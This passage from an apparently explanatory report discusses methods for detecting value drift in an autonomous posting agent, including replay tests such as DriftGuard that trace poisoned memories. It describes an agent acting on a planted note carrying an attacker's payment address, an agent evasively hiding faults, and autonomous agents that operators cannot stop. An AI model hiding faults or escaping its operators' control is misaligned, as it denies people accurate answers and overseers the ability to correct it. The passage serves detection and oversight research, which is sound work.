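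Because a model's answers vary, the researchers have to ask each question many times. With 20 runs of each of the 50 questions, each combination gives 1,000 answers. If these were independent, the margin of error for both effects in the table would be about 2.5 points. The effect of the feed is far larger than that, but the effect of the memory is just small enough to be chance. The researchers would need about 6,500 answers for each combination to reduce the margin to one point. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so adding new questions would help more than repeating the existing ones.

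The test also needs a control copy of Pincer that keeps the first-day files and feed, never posts or saves anything, and answers the same questions every week. If the copy hides 10% of faults in both February and August, the model and the software have probably not changed in a way that affects the results. If the figure rises to 25%, something outside Pincer's memory and feed has changed, most likely the provider's model.

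The current memory is also much longer than the first day's, and extra text can affect a model whatever its content. Tallam's follow-up experiment could not rule out this effect of length. Researchers could test for it by giving another copy of the model equally long notes on unrelated subjects.

Even if the test shows that memory has a large effect, this would not prove autonomous drift, because a person could have planted the notes. The edit history is needed to show how they got there.

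### Finding the note responsible

If the memory does matter, the next step is to find which note is responsible. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this in *DriftGuard* by replaying an agent's decisions. They restore the agent's state just before it acts and let it continue twice, once with its memories intact and once after another model has removed the suspicious part of a single memory. Everything else stays the same, including the random numbers used to pick words. They then check whether the agent acts differently, whether an attack or a rule violation disappears, and whether a task that had failed now succeeds.

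They repeat each comparison three times and accept the majority result. Since their agents retrieve four memories at a time, fully checking one decision takes 15 continuations, three with the memories intact and three with each of the four memories altered. That is too slow to do while an agent is working, so they also trained a smaller model to predict the results.

Reading the memories is a poor substitute for such replays. In one of the paper's examples, an agent booking a flight has an odd-looking but harmless note and a routine-looking note containing an attacker's payment address. Only changing the routine-looking note prevents the theft. In tests with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the trained model found 55% to 73% of the memories the replays identified as responsible, at a setting where it wrongly flagged 10% of the others. Claude Opus 5, given the same information and a few examples,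 found 40% to 56%.

Pan and colleagues built the method to catch poisoned memories in agents that use tools, and what they call memory drift is not value drift. Researchers would have to make several changes to apply the method to Pincer. One is to remove related notes together as well as one at a time, because removing a single note would fail if another had the same effect. Pincer's MEMORY.md has a note that questions about bugs are usually bait, and its SOUL.md has the line "I don't take the bait", so Pincer might stay evasive after losing either one.

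A majority vote would also miss small but real changes in a tendency. If removing a note changed Pincer's answer in 30% of replays, a majority of three replays would show the change only about 22% of the time. Running many more replays and counting how often the answer changes would be a better way to study values.

### When only the posts survive

An outsider who has only the posts can't run any of these tests, but can still find evidence against some explanations. The outsider should save copies as posts appear, because the site or an intruder may later alter them. They should then compare replies from different months to people who asked the account about the same subject in a similar way, instead of comparing all its posts. Whoever scores the replies shouldn't know their dates.

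Comparing an account with similar ones can show how much of a change is shared. In another invented example, Pincer's share of evasive replies rises by 30 percentage points over six months, while the average rise among long-standing accounts in the same submolts is 26. Most of Pincer's change probably comes from something the accounts have in common, such as the feed, the site's instructions or a popular model. The remaining four points could be drift, chance or an edit by Pincer's operator.

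An outsider can also ask the account the same questions in public every month. This gives better comparisons than searching an archive, but the operator may recognise the test and pick a suitable answer, and the agent may save the questions in its memory. If the answers still change, the outsider can report the change but can only guess whether the model, the operator or the memory caused it. An operator who has published hashes of the records can later show which by releasing the records.

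### What the records would cost

Storage costs little, because a year's records come to less than two gigabytes if an account generates 50 drafts a day and each context takes up 100 kilobytes. Testing costs more, because collecting 1,000 answers for each of the four combinations requires the model to process 4,000 contexts, and the untouched copy and the unrelated notes require more runs.

How long a proof takes depends on the method. In tests by Grigor and colleagues, a request to GPT-4o took 2.2 seconds without a notary. With one, the first message took 3.3 seconds and the thirty-second took 7.3, because the conversation had grown longer. These delays hardly matter for an agent that posts every half hour. A purely mathematical proof that a model ran correctly is not yet practical, since even a network with 61,000 weights needed about 15 seconds for each unit of output.

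Privacy is a harder problem, because an agent's memory may include its operator's plans, passwords and family matters, and its context may include private messages from people who never agreed to take part in research. Notarised records allow an operator to hide parts of an exchange, such as keys or the prompt, but a reader who can't see the prompt can't judge whether a change to it caused the shift. A published hash of the prompt at least shows that it changed and when, and the operator could show the text to a researcher in confidence.

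Operators also lose control if they lock themselves out. Ayrey filtered racist drafts out of Truth Terminal's posts, but during the seven days TEE_HEE's makers could stop a post only by switching off the machine. Some designs would remove even that option. Allen and colleagues list unstoppable autonomous agents among the dangers of combining AI with cryptocurrency.

Publishing full records would also reduce some accounts' appeal. Followers who could read all of Truth Terminal's rejected drafts might find that much of its wit came from Ayrey's choices. TEE_HEE attracted interest because it offered proof of independence, and Nous Research compared ordinary AI accounts to a tightrope walker wearing safety ropes. According to Phala, someone unconnected with the project created a token called $TEE 34 minutes after the announcement, and its total value on paper reached $45 million. An operator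 who profits from an account's apparent independence therefore has a reason to publish an attestation, but much less reason to publish the prompt or the rejected drafts.
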